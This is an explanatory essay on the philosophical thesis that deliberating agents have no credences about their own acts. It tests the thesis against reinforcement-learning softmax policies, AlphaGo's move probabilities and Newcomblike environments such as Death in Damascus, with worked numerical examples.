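# Do learning agents and language models have credences about their own acts?

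## The thesis that a deliberating agent has no credence in its own acts

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Theorists of rational choice use credences to represent what an agent thinks about things like the weather, a horse race or a rival's plans. An *act credence* is an agent's credence that it will perform an act it is still deciding whether to perform. Since the 1970s, theorists have disagreed about whether an agent can have act credences. The *no-act-credence thesis* is the claim that a deliberating agent should have none. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued for this thesis in 1977, and Isaac Levi defended much the same view for nearly two decades under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

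Spohn and Levi had human choosers in mind, but several kinds of computer program look like counterexamples. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical rewards) often computes a probability for each available action, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of one) that it might write next. If those numbers are credences, many working systems routinely do what Spohn and Levi thought no rational agent should do. Whether they are credences depends on exactly what the thesis rules out and why.

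### A choice at dinner

*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) uses the running example of a diner who must order red wine or white. Each order is an option, meaning something she can do and takes to be up to her. Suppose she knows that one bottle in ten of the house red is corked. On some scale of value, a sound glass of red is worth 10 to her, a corked glass 0, and the white always 6. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by her credence that the option would lead to it. For the red that is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and for the white it is 6. The standard rule is to take an option with the highest expected value, so she should order the red.

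Her credence of 0.1 that the bottle is corked is about the world, and one way to measure it is to offer her a bet. A bet has a price and a stake, which is the prize she collects if the proposition is true. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, call a bet fair for an agent who would be as willing to buy it as to sell it. The agent's betting rate is the price of a fair bet divided by its stake. If 10 cents is her fair price for a ticket that pays one euro if the bottle is corked, her betting rate is 0.1. On the betting interpretation, this rate is her credence. Frank Ramsey built the first systematic theory of partial belief on this idea in 1926. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that he took a degree of belief to be, roughly, the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it, so anyone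 who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

The disputed proposition is "I will order the red", which the diner considers while choosing from the wine list. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, states two theses about it. He writes U_K for the set of hypotheses about which option the agent will carry out, with one hypothesis for each option. Here the two hypotheses are that the diner will order the red and that she will order the white. A hypothesis is a *serious possibility* for an agent if nothing the agent fully believes rules it out. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent X "should judge every element of U_K to be a serious possibility". The diner should therefore not be certain that she will order the red, since that would rule out the white.

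Levi means something stricter by certainty than probability 1. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads converges to one half with probability 1, yet it remains possible that it will not. Similarly, an option can have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, stated the weak thesis as a ban on the values 0 and 1, and Levi thought that formulation was too strong.

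The strong thesis goes much further and holds that "no sentence expressing an element of U_K should be assigned a probability". The ban also covers combinations of options, so if rosé is on the list too, the diner should have no credence that she will order "red or white". On Levi's view, she may be sure that she will order exactly one of the wines on offer, but she can predict nothing more about tonight's order.

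### Levi's argument from betting

Levi's argument starts by assuming what he rejects, that the diner has a credence in ordering the red and that this credence fixes what she would pay for a bet on it. Someone offers her a ticket at a take-it-or-leave-it price P, and the ticket pays 1 (on the same scale as the wines) if she orders the red. Since she controls both the order and the purchase, she has four options.

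| What she does | Value to her | Value if P = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders red, buys the ticket | 9 + 1 − P | 9.60 |
| Orders red, no ticket | 9 | 9.00 |
| Orders white, buys the ticket | 6 − P | 5.60 |
| Orders white, no ticket | 6 | 6.00 |

At any price below 1, she does best to buy the ticket and order the red. At exactly 1 she breaks even on the ticket, and above 1 she does better to order the red without it. So the most she would pay is the full stake, and her betting rate for "I will order the red" is 1. Levi stresses that not even an infinitesimal is taken off the stake, and he concludes that she must be absolutely certain that she will order the red.

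By the weak thesis, if she is certain that she will order the red, ordering the white is no longer a serious possibility for her, so the red is her only option. The same reasoning applies to any choice in which she prefers some options to others. With three wines, two of them tied for best, her rate for "one of the two best" is 1, so the third is no longer an option. Levi calls an option *admissible* if the rule of choice permits it. The admissible options are therefore always the same as the available ones, and the rule is empty because it never excludes anything. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he avoids it by denying that she has the credence.

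Rabinowicz thought the argument proved too much. If the diner likes the two wines equally, the same reasoning seems to make her certain that she will order the red and also certain that she will order the white. Levi agrees that this would be absurd and replies that a tie leaves her price for either ticket undetermined, though it fixes her rate for "red or white" at 1. The reply is not fully convincing. If an indifferent diner is offered only a ticket on the red, buying it and ordering the red is again her best option at any price below the stake, and the same holds for the white if she is offered only that ticket. In that case, the procedure can hardly be measuring what she believed before the offer.

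Levi says that his argument depends on equating credence with betting rate, and he admits that he left this condition unstated in earlier versions. He allows that a person can attach probabilities to her own options as she deliberates, provided that she never uses them to compute expected values, and he does not accuse anyone of incoherence. Such probabilities are then "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He rules out a credence about her present act that also functions as credences ordinarily do.

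### Control and mere prediction

Rabinowicz also objected that if the diner has any doubt that she will order the red after buying the ticket, she will surely hesitate to pay nearly the full stake for it, since she can gain almost nothing. Levi answers that she cannot have this doubt in the situation he describes, because ordering the red with the ticket in hand is itself one of her options, and to regard something as an option is to believe that choosing it will bring it about.

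He contrasts this with a case in which she does not control the order, because her companion will order for both of them or a habit she cannot resist will decide. Her only options now are to buy or refuse a ticket on the red. Unless she thinks wishfully, her liking for red does not affect what the ticket is worth, and she should pay according to how likely she thinks the red is. Levi accepts a credence here because she is not deliberating about the wine, so deliberation does not crowd out prediction.

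She can also have credences tonight about her own later choices, such as what she will order next Tuesday, provided that she is not making those choices tonight. Ramsey drew this distinction in a 1929 footnote that Liu and Price quote, where he says that one can treat a future voluntary action as a question of fact, but only by "dissociating one's future self". The thesis therefore covers only propositions about acts that the agent is currently choosing and takes to be under its control.

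### Spohn's argument that act credences are idle

Spohn's main argument, which does not depend on bets, is that an agent can rank her options without any credence about which one she will choose. The diner needs to know only what each option would probably lead to and how much she would like it. Her 9 for the red came from the chance of a corked bottle and the value of a good one, and it would be the same whether she thought herself 20 or 95 per cent likely to order the red. "At no place does there enter any subjective probability for an act", Spohn wrote in the 1977 passage that Hájek quotes. He concluded that a model of decision should leave such probabilities out. Theorists attribute credences and values to people because these explain their choices and can be inferred from them, and a number that affects neither choices nor preferences could not be inferred from either.

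Spohn added a point about bets that is close to Levi's: a person's willingness to bet on her own act depends on the net gain, not on the odds. Suppose the diner values the white at 3 less than the red. She will not buy a ticket that pays 1 if she orders the white, since the prize doesn't make up for the worse wine. She will buy one that pays 10 at any price below 7, and one that pays 100 at any price below 97, because she can then order the white and still come out ahead. The most she would pay, as a fraction of the prize, therefore rises from 0 to 0.7 to 0.97 as the prize grows. Spohn specifies small stakes, which remove this variation, but the fraction is then 0 if she prefers the red and 1 if she prefers the white. In both cases her bets reveal her preferences, not her expectations about what she will order.

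### Three replies

Rabinowicz, whose 2002 paper is the standard criticism, grants that bets on one's own present acts go wrong in this way, but he attributes the problem to using bets to measure credence. When the offer of a bet changes how likely the event is, a person's probability no longer translates into a willingness to bet, but he thinks this is no reason to deny that she has one. In his view, credences are less closely linked to betting rates than Ramsey's successors supposed. This blocks the first step of Levi's argument, because a betting rate of 1 implies certainty only if credences equal betting rates. It does not affect Spohn's argument from idleness.

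James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory (which ranks acts by what they would cause), responds to the charge that credences about one's own acts are idle in papers of 2002 and 2007 that Liu and Price quote at length. He concedes that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it", and that an act's probability should never figure in the calculation of its own expected value. He calls act probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory", which is close to Levi's word for them. But he thinks theorists need them to explain how a decision comes about and what it is for an agent to see an act as under its control. On his account, the diner's confidence that she is deciding on the red rises and falls as she compares the wines, and when it reaches certainty she has decided. Forming a belief this way would be wishful thinking about anything else, but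 it is legitimate here because beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, since whichever one she arrives at supplies the evidence for its own truth. She may therefore set aside earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce calls this principle evidential autonomy and restricts it to the choice she is currently making.

Hájek rejects the thesis and answers Levi's argument premise by premise. He argues that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain, she may still have to work out which option is the rational one, and until she has finished, inferior options remain possible for all she knows. The first of these objections has force only if credence is not equated with betting rate, as Hájek holds, because Levi derives the certainty from the bets. Hájek also distinguishes two senses of "available". The diner may be sure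 that she will order the red and still be able to order the white, so the white is available to her in one sense but not the other. Against the betting equation, he says that he is highly confident every night that he will fall asleep, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so he would lie awake until five. In reply to the claim that act credences are idle, he lists theories that use them. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which an agent starts with some credence in each option, computes expected values, raises its credence in the options that look better than the status quo, and repeats until one option is close to 1. And if the diner lets a fair coin settle a tie between the wines, then in Hájek's view she is rationally required to give each a credence of one half.

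### Can one be certain and still decide?

The ambiguity that Hájek found in "available" is a problem for the weak thesis as well as the strong one. In *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026), Hieronymi argues that an agent can be certain what it will do and still have a decision to make. She distinguishes outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are impervious to the agent's decisions. If someone carries a gene with a 30 per cent chance of causing a fatal illness, and nothing she does will alter that chance, the outcome is uncertain but impervious, so she has nothing to decide. Now suppose a trusted friend assures her that she will adopt a particular child, and she believes it. She is certain of the outcome, but she has not yet come to see the reasons as her friend predicts she will, so she still has to decide, and she knows the outcome depends on that decision. She can work through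 it without ceasing to believe her friend. Hieronymi remarks that, if anything, each step towards the adoption would confirm how well the friend knows her.

If that is right, Levi's argument fails even if we accept all his claims about bets. The diner could be certain that she will choose the red, with a betting rate of 1, and the white would still be an option, one that the rule of choice excludes on its merits. Levi would presumably reply that what is seriously possible for an agent depends on what she fully believes, so an option she is certain not to take is not an option from her point of view. The adoption case is a fairly strong reason to doubt that this is the sense of "option" that matters in deliberation.

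Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, replies to Hájek with two cases adapted from Berislav Marušić. In one, a person thinking of running a marathon has kept 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. In the other, she has no trouble with training but must win her place in a lottery, again with a 30 per cent chance. A bookmaker should give the same odds on both. Vavova argues that the runner should not view them alike, because keeping to the training is up to her and winning the lottery is not. Treating her own resolve as a lottery is a factual mistake that may cause her to fail. Her record of broken resolutions still gives her a reason to find a training partner, just as the statistics on relapse give a smoker a reason not to quit without support. Vavova concludes only that deliberation changes the role a self-prediction may play, without eliminating it.

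### Liu and Price's diagnosis

Hájek's most general complaint is that the thesis would leave gaps in an agent's beliefs. In the afternoon, the diner may have a credence of one half that she will order red. According to the thesis, she must lose that credence when she opens the wine list and regain it when she closes it, although she has learned nothing that would justify either change. The gaps also extend to beliefs about things other than the agent's own acts. If a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq, he can have no credence that his wife will worry.

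Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps in credence are ordinary. (The title plays on Hájek's name for the thesis, Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences.) In their example, the detective Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it shows. She would mislead people if she reported 75 per cent confidence now, but she has no newer figure to give. Any reasoner who takes time to update will have such gaps, and deliberation is a way of updating one's view of what one will do.

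That makes the gaps harmless but doesn't explain why deliberation must produce one. Liu and Price explain this using what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. A person who is asked whether she believes that it is raining considers whether it is raining, rather than inspecting her mind for a belief. Moran thinks that action works the same way. A person who is asked what she is going to do, and has yet to decide, considers what to do, and her answer gives her knowledge of what she will do. Evidence about herself can also give her such knowledge, but not while she is making the decision. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guest house who asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. For a guest who is still making up his mind, the second question is no different from the first.

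On this reading, the thesis applies to little besides the evidence-based predictions an agent might make about its own act while choosing it. A tentative intention, reached by partial deliberation, can also be called a credence, as Joyce does and Levi does not. Since Joyce also holds that the agent may ignore prior evidence about its act, Liu and Price conclude that he and Levi agree on the substance and differ over the word "belief". The word "agent" can also be used more or less broadly. For example, a man's phone might have an assistant, Siri, that forecasts his choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings. The man and his phone together have a probability for the act he is now choosing, but Liu and Price doubt that it belongs to the agent, because the phone bears no responsibility for the decision. They also describe creatures with built-in randomisers, which act more like learning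 programs.

Liu and Price's diagnosis explains the quarrel between Levi and Joyce, but it does not fit Hájek's view as well. He thinks the diner can use her past orders, and a faint inclination towards red that only she can feel, as evidence while she is still choosing. Hieronymi's prospective parent likewise relies on a friend's testimony as evidence throughout her decision. In both cases someone predicts her own act from evidence while deliberating, which Liu and Price say is impossible, so changing the vocabulary will not settle who is right.

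### Four tests

The disagreements above concern four separate features that a probability may or may not have. When a number seems to be an artificial agent's credence in its own act, we can ask whether it has each feature. The answers leave open whether the system deliberates at all.

1. Is the probability a state of the agent about its act, or a property of the mechanism that produces the act? A coin that settles the diner's order gives the red a *chance* of one half, chance being the objective probability with which a mechanism produces an outcome, whether or not anyone has a belief about it. The diner's belief that the coin is fair is a further fact, about her. Only a state of the agent itself can be an act credence, which also excludes the forecast on the phone, at least for anyone who does not count the phone as part of the agent.

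2. Does it concern the act that the agent is now choosing? Levi, Spohn and their critics all accept credences about other people's acts and about one's own acts on other occasions. A system that predicts what it will do tomorrow, or what a copy of it would do in some imagined situation, is no counterexample to the thesis.

3. Does it enter the evaluation of the present options? At dinner it would have to alter the 9 or the 6. If it does not, it may still be an act credence, but an idle one of the sort that Levi allowed and Spohn thought pointless to posit.

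4. Would it equal the agent's betting rate? By Levi's calculation an agent that controls its act and prefers it to the alternatives has a rate of 1. Suppose a system gives 0.7 to an act of that kind. Then either the 0.7 is not a credence in Ramsey's sense, or credences and betting rates come apart, as Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek believe.

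## An agent that samples its acts from a softmax policy

Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, describes an agent interacting with an environment. The agent receives observations and selects actions. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, a number the designer uses to indicate what the agent should achieve. The agent's objective is to maximise its total reward over time.

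Many useful actions earn no reward themselves. In Haas's example of making coffee, drinking it may be the only rewarding step, but grinding the beans still has a high expected value because it leads to the drinking. That value depends on whether the agent goes on to brew and drink the coffee, and so on the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. An *action value*, written Q, is the expected total reward from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards.

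A policy can be random. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, define it as a probability distribution over actions that gives "how likely the agent is to take" each one. Their simulated agents take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, a rule known as ε-greedy. A *softmax policy* makes finer distinctions. It takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature T:

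π(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(x)/T), where the sum runs over all available actions x.

Suppose an agent has two options, a and b, with action values 1 and 0, and the temperature T is 1. Then exp(1) is 2.718 and exp(0) is 1, so π(a) = 2.718/3.718 = 0.731. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, does a if the number is below 0.731, and otherwise does b. Designers add this randomness because an agent that always took the action that looked best might never discover that it had misjudged the others. They control the amount of randomness by setting the temperature. With the same action values, the probability of a is 0.881 when T is 0.5 and 0.622 when T is 2.

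The 0.731 looks like what Levi and Spohn ruled out, because it is a probability inside the agent for an act the agent is about to perform.

### How training changes the probabilities

Many learners do hold clear predictions, namely their estimates of value. Haas explains one way of improving these estimates, temporal-difference learning, with a weather forecast. If a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday says 60 per cent, she can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday. In the same way, the learner moves each estimate of future reward towards the estimate it makes a step later. An estimate that is too high comes down because the predicted reward does not arrive.

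Action probabilities change for a different reason. A *policy-gradient* learner, one of the standard kinds, keeps a number h for each act, known as its preference, and puts the preferences into the softmax formula in place of the values. After each act it compares the reward r with the average reward so far, m. If the act was a, it then changes the preference for a by this rule, in which the step size α sets how fast it learns:

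h(a) ← h(a) + α (r − m)(1 − π(a))

When there are only two acts, the preference for the act not taken changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With preferences of 1 for a and 0 for b, a again has probability 0.731. If α is 1 and the agent does a and receives a reward 0.5 above the average, the preference for a rises by 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.134, the preference for b falls by the same amount, and the probability of a rises to 0.781. If the reward is 0.5 below the average instead, the probability of a falls to 0.675.

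When the learner does a, to which it gave a probability of 0.731, and the reward is poor, training lowers that probability. No sensible way of scoring forecasts would favor this change, because a happened and a higher probability would have been a better forecast. The factor 1 − π(a) is the step that would improve a forecast under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The policy-gradient rule multiplies this step by the reward relative to the average, so it does not reward accuracy itself.

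Scoring the probabilities for accuracy would be pointless in any case. The program draws its acts from them, so as long as the number stays at 0.731, the agent does act a about 73 per cent of the time, and corrections under the logarithmic score cancel out on average. If a fault in the random-number generator made a come up only 60 per cent of the time, engineers would repair the generator, because the policy is an instruction about how often to do a. If 0.731 were a forecast of the agent's behaviour, they would correct the number instead.

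Joyce would not object that the number cannot be wrong, since he thinks beliefs about one's own decisions make themselves true. But he also holds that a completed decision brings certainty, and the softmax agent's calculation ends at a probability of 0.731.

The same network's outputs can be predictions at one stage of training and probabilities of its own acts at another. Haas mentions AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by learning first from human games and then from games against itself. In the first stage, the network's probability for a move was a prediction of what a strong human would play, and training scored it as one. During self-play, the outputs became the probabilities of the program's own moves, and training adjusted them according to whether it won rather than how well they predicted human play.

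### Offering the agent a bet

Levi's argument depends on what an agent would pay for a ticket on its own act. If we offer the softmax agent a ticket that costs 0.9 and pays 1 when the agent does a, the agent has four combined options, and the softmax formula gives each a probability.

| What the agent does | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, with the ticket | 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1 | 0.4214 |
| a, without the ticket | 1 | 0.3813 |
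| b, with the ticket | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 0.0570 |
| b, without the ticket | 0 | 0.1403 |

The probability of a is the sum of the first two rows, 0.803, up from 0.731 before the ticket was offered. Rabinowicz describes this interference in people, and the softmax agent shows it without any beliefs about itself. Its purchases are also a poor guide to the probability of a because it buys the ticket in only 48 per cent of draws, even though the best option includes buying it.

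A greedy agent, which always takes the option with the highest value, buys the ticket at any price below 1 and does a. Its betting rate is therefore 1, as Levi calculated for an agent that controls the act. For a bettor who can see the softmax policy but cannot influence the draw, the fair price of a ticket on a is 0.731. He is like the diner whose companion orders for her, a case where Levi accepts a credence. The softmax agent only partly matches each case, because it values the four combinations as Levi's controlling agent does but leaves the choice among them to chance.

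The softmax agent has no unique betting rate for its own act if it decides about the ticket first. Suppose that it buys or refuses by comparing expected values, and then samples a or b with the ticket in hand. If it has paid a price P, a is worth 2 − P and b is worth −P. The gap between them is now 2, so the probability of a rises to 0.881 and the agent's expected value is 1.762 − P, compared with 0.731 without the ticket. The ticket is worth buying at any price up to 1.03, even though it pays out at most 1, because owning it makes the agent more likely to perform the better act. If the agent sells such a ticket instead, it receives P and owes 1 whenever it does a, so both acts are worth P and selling is better than refusing at any price above 0.731. At every price between 0.731 and 1.03, the agent therefore does better by either buying or selling than by refusing. Rabinowicz defines a betting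 rate on the assumption that an agent's highest buying price equals its lowest selling price, and this agent violates that assumption.

Rabinowicz's more careful procedure avoids this problem. The agent commits to a price with no idea whether the other party will require it to buy the ticket or sell it, so the commitment gives it no reason to favour either act. Rabinowicz assumes that the agent judges the commitment by whichever side is worse for it. At a price of 0.9, the worse side is buying, which loses 0.169 on average. At 0.6, it is selling, which loses 0.131. The only price at which neither side loses is 0.731. The procedure therefore recovers the policy's probability, but only from an agent that can use its own 0.731 to price a bet, and an ordinary learner has no component that does this.

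### Two creatures with dice in their heads

Liu and Price describe two imaginary creatures that let a built-in randomiser decide what they do. Partial Dice Head carries a coin and moves left if it lands heads and right if it lands tails. While the coin is in the air, the creature can do other things, such as considering evidence about how the coin will land. If it knows the coin is fair, it has a credence of one half that it is about to move left. If something inside it can bias the coin, it can take that into account. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its central processor and tosses that, and a small separate part plugs the processor back in. During the toss it cannot assess evidence about anything, so it has no credence about its next move.

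Liu and Price suggest that people may be somewhat like Total Dice Head. If choosing takes up all of a person's attention, she cannot also weigh evidence about what she will choose. They regard this as a possible fact about humans that would not apply to every agent.

The standard learner is built more like Partial Dice Head. It calculates 0.731, passes the number to a random-number generator and carries out the result, and its processor stays online during the draw. But no part of it considers how the draw will go. Unlike Total Dice Head, which loses its beliefs about its own behaviour for the length of a toss, the learner never has such beliefs. When it acts, it uses 0.731 only to sample its act.

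The number doesn't affect how the agent evaluates its present options either. The value of a is 1 whether its probability under the policy is 0.731 or 0.2. If we treat that probability as a belief, Spohn's complaint that act probabilities are idle therefore applies to it exactly. The probabilities of *later* acts do affect value, because Orseau and colleagues define the value of an action by holding the present action fixed and averaging over the next one using the policy's probabilities. If a previous move would bring the agent to the choice between a and b, the value of that move includes 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0 (discounted for delay). In evaluating that move, the agent uses the policy's probabilities as it would use credences about a future act, and Levi always allowed credences of that kind.

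Orseau and colleagues also use such probabilities as the credences of an observer, in their case a program that watches a triangle move around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The program calculates how probable the triangle's moves would be if the triangle were an agent heading for one of the balloons, and how probable they would be if it were a device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. Starting from even odds, the program uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the triangle is an agent. Devices in this framework also have probabilities for their outputs. For example, the model of a device that follows walls allows for occasional wrong turns. Nobody would say that such a device believes it may be about to turn the wrong way, so having a distribution over one's next acts is not enough for having credences about them.

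### Matching credences to known chances

So far the 0.731 looks like a chance. But it seems that an agent that knows the chances of its own acts should have credences that match them, and this is the best argument for treating a policy as a source of act credences. Hájek relies on David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. Hájek imagines an agent who learns, while still deliberating, the chance that it will choose a particular option. The principle requires the agent to adopt that chance as its credence, but the no-act-credence thesis forbids it.

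The softmax agent fits this description unusually well. It does not need to discover the chance of a, because that number is stored in its memory and determines what the generator does. An onlooker who read that memory would be irrational to expect a with any other probability, and it would be odd if the onlooker were entitled to the number and the agent were not. The argument does not use betting rates, so Levi's calculation does not affect it. But the principle only specifies which credence a rational agent should have, and an ordinary learner has no credence about its acts. It would need an added component that reads the policy and treats it as a forecast, as Partial Dice Head does with its coin. Such a component would be easy to program, so the question is whether the thesis rules out the credence of a learner that has one.

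Hájek also points to the decision theorist Frank Arntzenius, who understands a *mixed decision*, a decision to perform each of several acts with a certain probability, as the state in which deliberation ends. On his view, the agent repeatedly revises its credences in its options until they stop changing, possibly well short of 0 and 1, and these final credences *are* the decision. This doesn't help with our example, because a is better than b throughout deliberation, so the agent would keep raising its credence in a until it came close to 1. Its credences could settle at 0.731 only if the values of the acts depended on how likely it was to perform them.

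### The mixture as the option

A defender of the thesis can accept the credence of 0.731 and deny that it is an act credence. On this view, the agent's option is the mixture, that is, letting the generator do a with probability 0.731 and b with probability 0.269. Levi would not count a itself as an option, because he counts only what the agent believes its choice will bring about, and adopting the mixture does not guarantee a. Once the agent has adopted the mixture, it does not control whether a happens, so Levi has no objection to its having a credence about a. He would object to a credence that the agent will adopt this mixture rather than another, but the program contains no such credence, because the softmax formula computes the mixture directly from the values.

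This reply has the awkward implication that a robot that turns left because of its random number generator's output has not chosen to turn left, however much its learning affected the odds. Defenders of the thesis can probably accept this, since by "option" they mean something that deliberation settles.

The reply also assumes that nothing can intervene between the draw and the act. If the agent can see the result first and ignore it, then when the draw comes up b, it can still do a, which is worth 1 to it, while b is worth 0. An agent that maximises value will overrule every such draw, so it will certainly do a, and 0.731 is then only the chance that the draw comes up a. If it overrules half of the draws that come up b, the chance of a is 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.866. To know this chance, the agent would need to know how likely it is to overrule the draw, which it is now deciding. Hájek's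 argument then has no known chance to start from, unless someone else tells the agent what it is. The reply therefore survives an override in most cases, though in a different form. The override makes a an option, which it is not when the draw is final, but the chance of a is then no longer 0.731.

Hájek's diner, who lets a fair coin settle a tie, is a harder case. She could overrule the coin, but she has no reason to and may be almost certain that she won't. Her credence that she will order the red is then about one half, though she can still order either wine. A defender of Levi can reply that while the coin is in the air she has settled on obeying it and is no longer choosing, and that if she starts weighing the wines again, her credence of one half disappears. This reply is consistent, but it needs a sharp boundary between deliberating and being free to resume deliberating at any moment.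 A more direct reply is that one half is not her betting rate, since she would buy a ticket on the red at 0.9 and then order the red. That settles the matter only for those who accept that credences are betting rates, and Hájek and Rabinowicz do not.

An agent that can overrule its first suggestion may also have a use for predictions about itself. AlphaGo Zero has a network that gives each legal move a probability. A search then explores what might follow from the moves, and in match play the program makes the move that the search has explored most. Training adjusts the network's probabilities to match the proportions in which the search explored the moves, so in this program the probabilities are scored for accuracy, as forecasts of how much its own search will explore each move. They also affect the search, which initially favours the moves that the network rates as probable. Rabinowicz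 suggests that act credences could play the same role in people, who might sensibly spend less time on an option they are unlikely to choose. The probabilities do not add to the estimated value of a move, but they influence which moves the program examines closely enough to find their value. They are therefore much better candidates for act credences than the 0.731 is, and they have a use, which Spohn supposed act credences could not have.

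## A value learner whose reward depends on its own action probabilities

The softmax agent's probability of 0.731 didn't affect the value of its acts, because the environment responded only to the act drawn. Some environments also respond to the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives driverless cars as an example. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which. The drop in accidents on careful days would presumably outweigh the longer journeys. If a manufacturer then sells many cars that are nearly always careful, other drivers will learn this, and some will cut them off or refuse to give way. Careful driving will then take longer than it did when the style was chosen at random, although the cars' manoeuvres are the same.

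Bell and colleagues call such a setting a *Newcomblike decision process*. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the reward and the next situation depend on the current situation and the action, but in a Newcomblike process they can also depend on the policy's action probabilities. A predictor might read these probabilities in the agent's source code or estimate them from many sampled actions, but it cannot foresee any one sample. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study related environments that can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour.

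### Death in Aleppo or Damascus

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) retells a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death's appointment book already names one of the two cities, based on reliable predictions, and the man will die if and only if he is in the city it names.

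A learning agent can face a version of this choice thousands of times. Let p be the probability that its policy chooses Aleppo. Each time, Death picks a city by an independent draw from the same policy, so Death is also in Aleppo with probability p. The agent gets nothing if they meet, 2 if it escapes in Aleppo and 1 if it escapes in Damascus. The action value of Aleppo is therefore 2(1 − p) and that of Damascus is p. The average reward is p × 2(1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 3p(1 − p).

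| Probability of Aleppo (p) | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The best policy is p = 1/2, which gives an average reward of 3/4. But under that policy, going to Aleppo gives twice the average reward of staying in Damascus, so a learner that compares the two acts will start going to Aleppo more often. The acts give equal average rewards only at p = 2/3, where the agent's average reward is 2/3.

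### Ratifiable policies

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it ever takes is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy. (Bell and colleagues call this strong ratifiability.) Always going to Aleppo is not ratifiable, because Death would always be there and staying in Damascus would give a reward of 1. Always staying in Damascus is not ratifiable either, for the same reason. A mixture is ratifiable only if the two acts are worth the same, so p = 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy here. The idea comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who used it to bring a notion of equilibrium into the theory of individual choice (Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*).

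Bell and colleagues prove that a very common type of learner, which estimates action values and chooses acts by comparing them, can only converge to a ratifiable policy. This holds if in the long run the agent almost always takes an act that its estimates rank highest, and if, whenever its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true action values under that policy. If the agent converged to a policy that sometimes took an inferior act, its estimates would eventually rank that act lower and it would stop taking it, so its policy could not have converged there.

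The learner can settle on a poor policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only an opaque box or also take a transparent box that always holds a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor samples from the agent's policy, the large prize is 10 and the small one is 5. Whatever the policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking only the opaque one, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, while always taking one box would earn 10. A learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on always taking one box, but one that stops exploring can, because it may never learn that the transparent box would add 5.

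In the Aleppo example, the ratifiable policy is not optimal because the action values leave out part of what a change of policy does. At p = 2/3 the two values are equal, but moving a little probability from Aleppo to Damascus still increases the agent's average reward, because it also sends Death to Damascus more often. If p falls by 0.01, the average reward for going to Aleppo rises by 0.02 and the average reward for staying in Damascus falls by 0.01. The agent goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, so it gains about 0.01 per round.

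The ratifiable policy is sometimes the best one. Bell and colleagues simulate a game in which every escape earns a reward of 10 and going to Aleppo earns 5 even when Death is there. Its ratifiable policy also goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, but in this game no other policy earns more.

### How the estimates drift

A softmax learner with a temperature of 0.1 and equal estimates for the two cities visits each half the time. Its average reward is then 1 in Aleppo and 0.5 in Damascus, so its estimates move apart. If they reach 0.8 for Aleppo and 0.6 for Damascus, the softmax formula gives Aleppo a probability p of 0.881. Death goes to Aleppo with the same probability, so the true values are 0.238 for Aleppo and 0.881 for Damascus. Further visits lower the estimate for Aleppo and raise the one for Damascus, which brings p down. If the learner updates its estimates in small steps, it settles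 where they match the true values under the policy they produce. At this temperature, that happens at p = 0.647, with estimates of 0.707 for Aleppo and 0.647 for Damascus.

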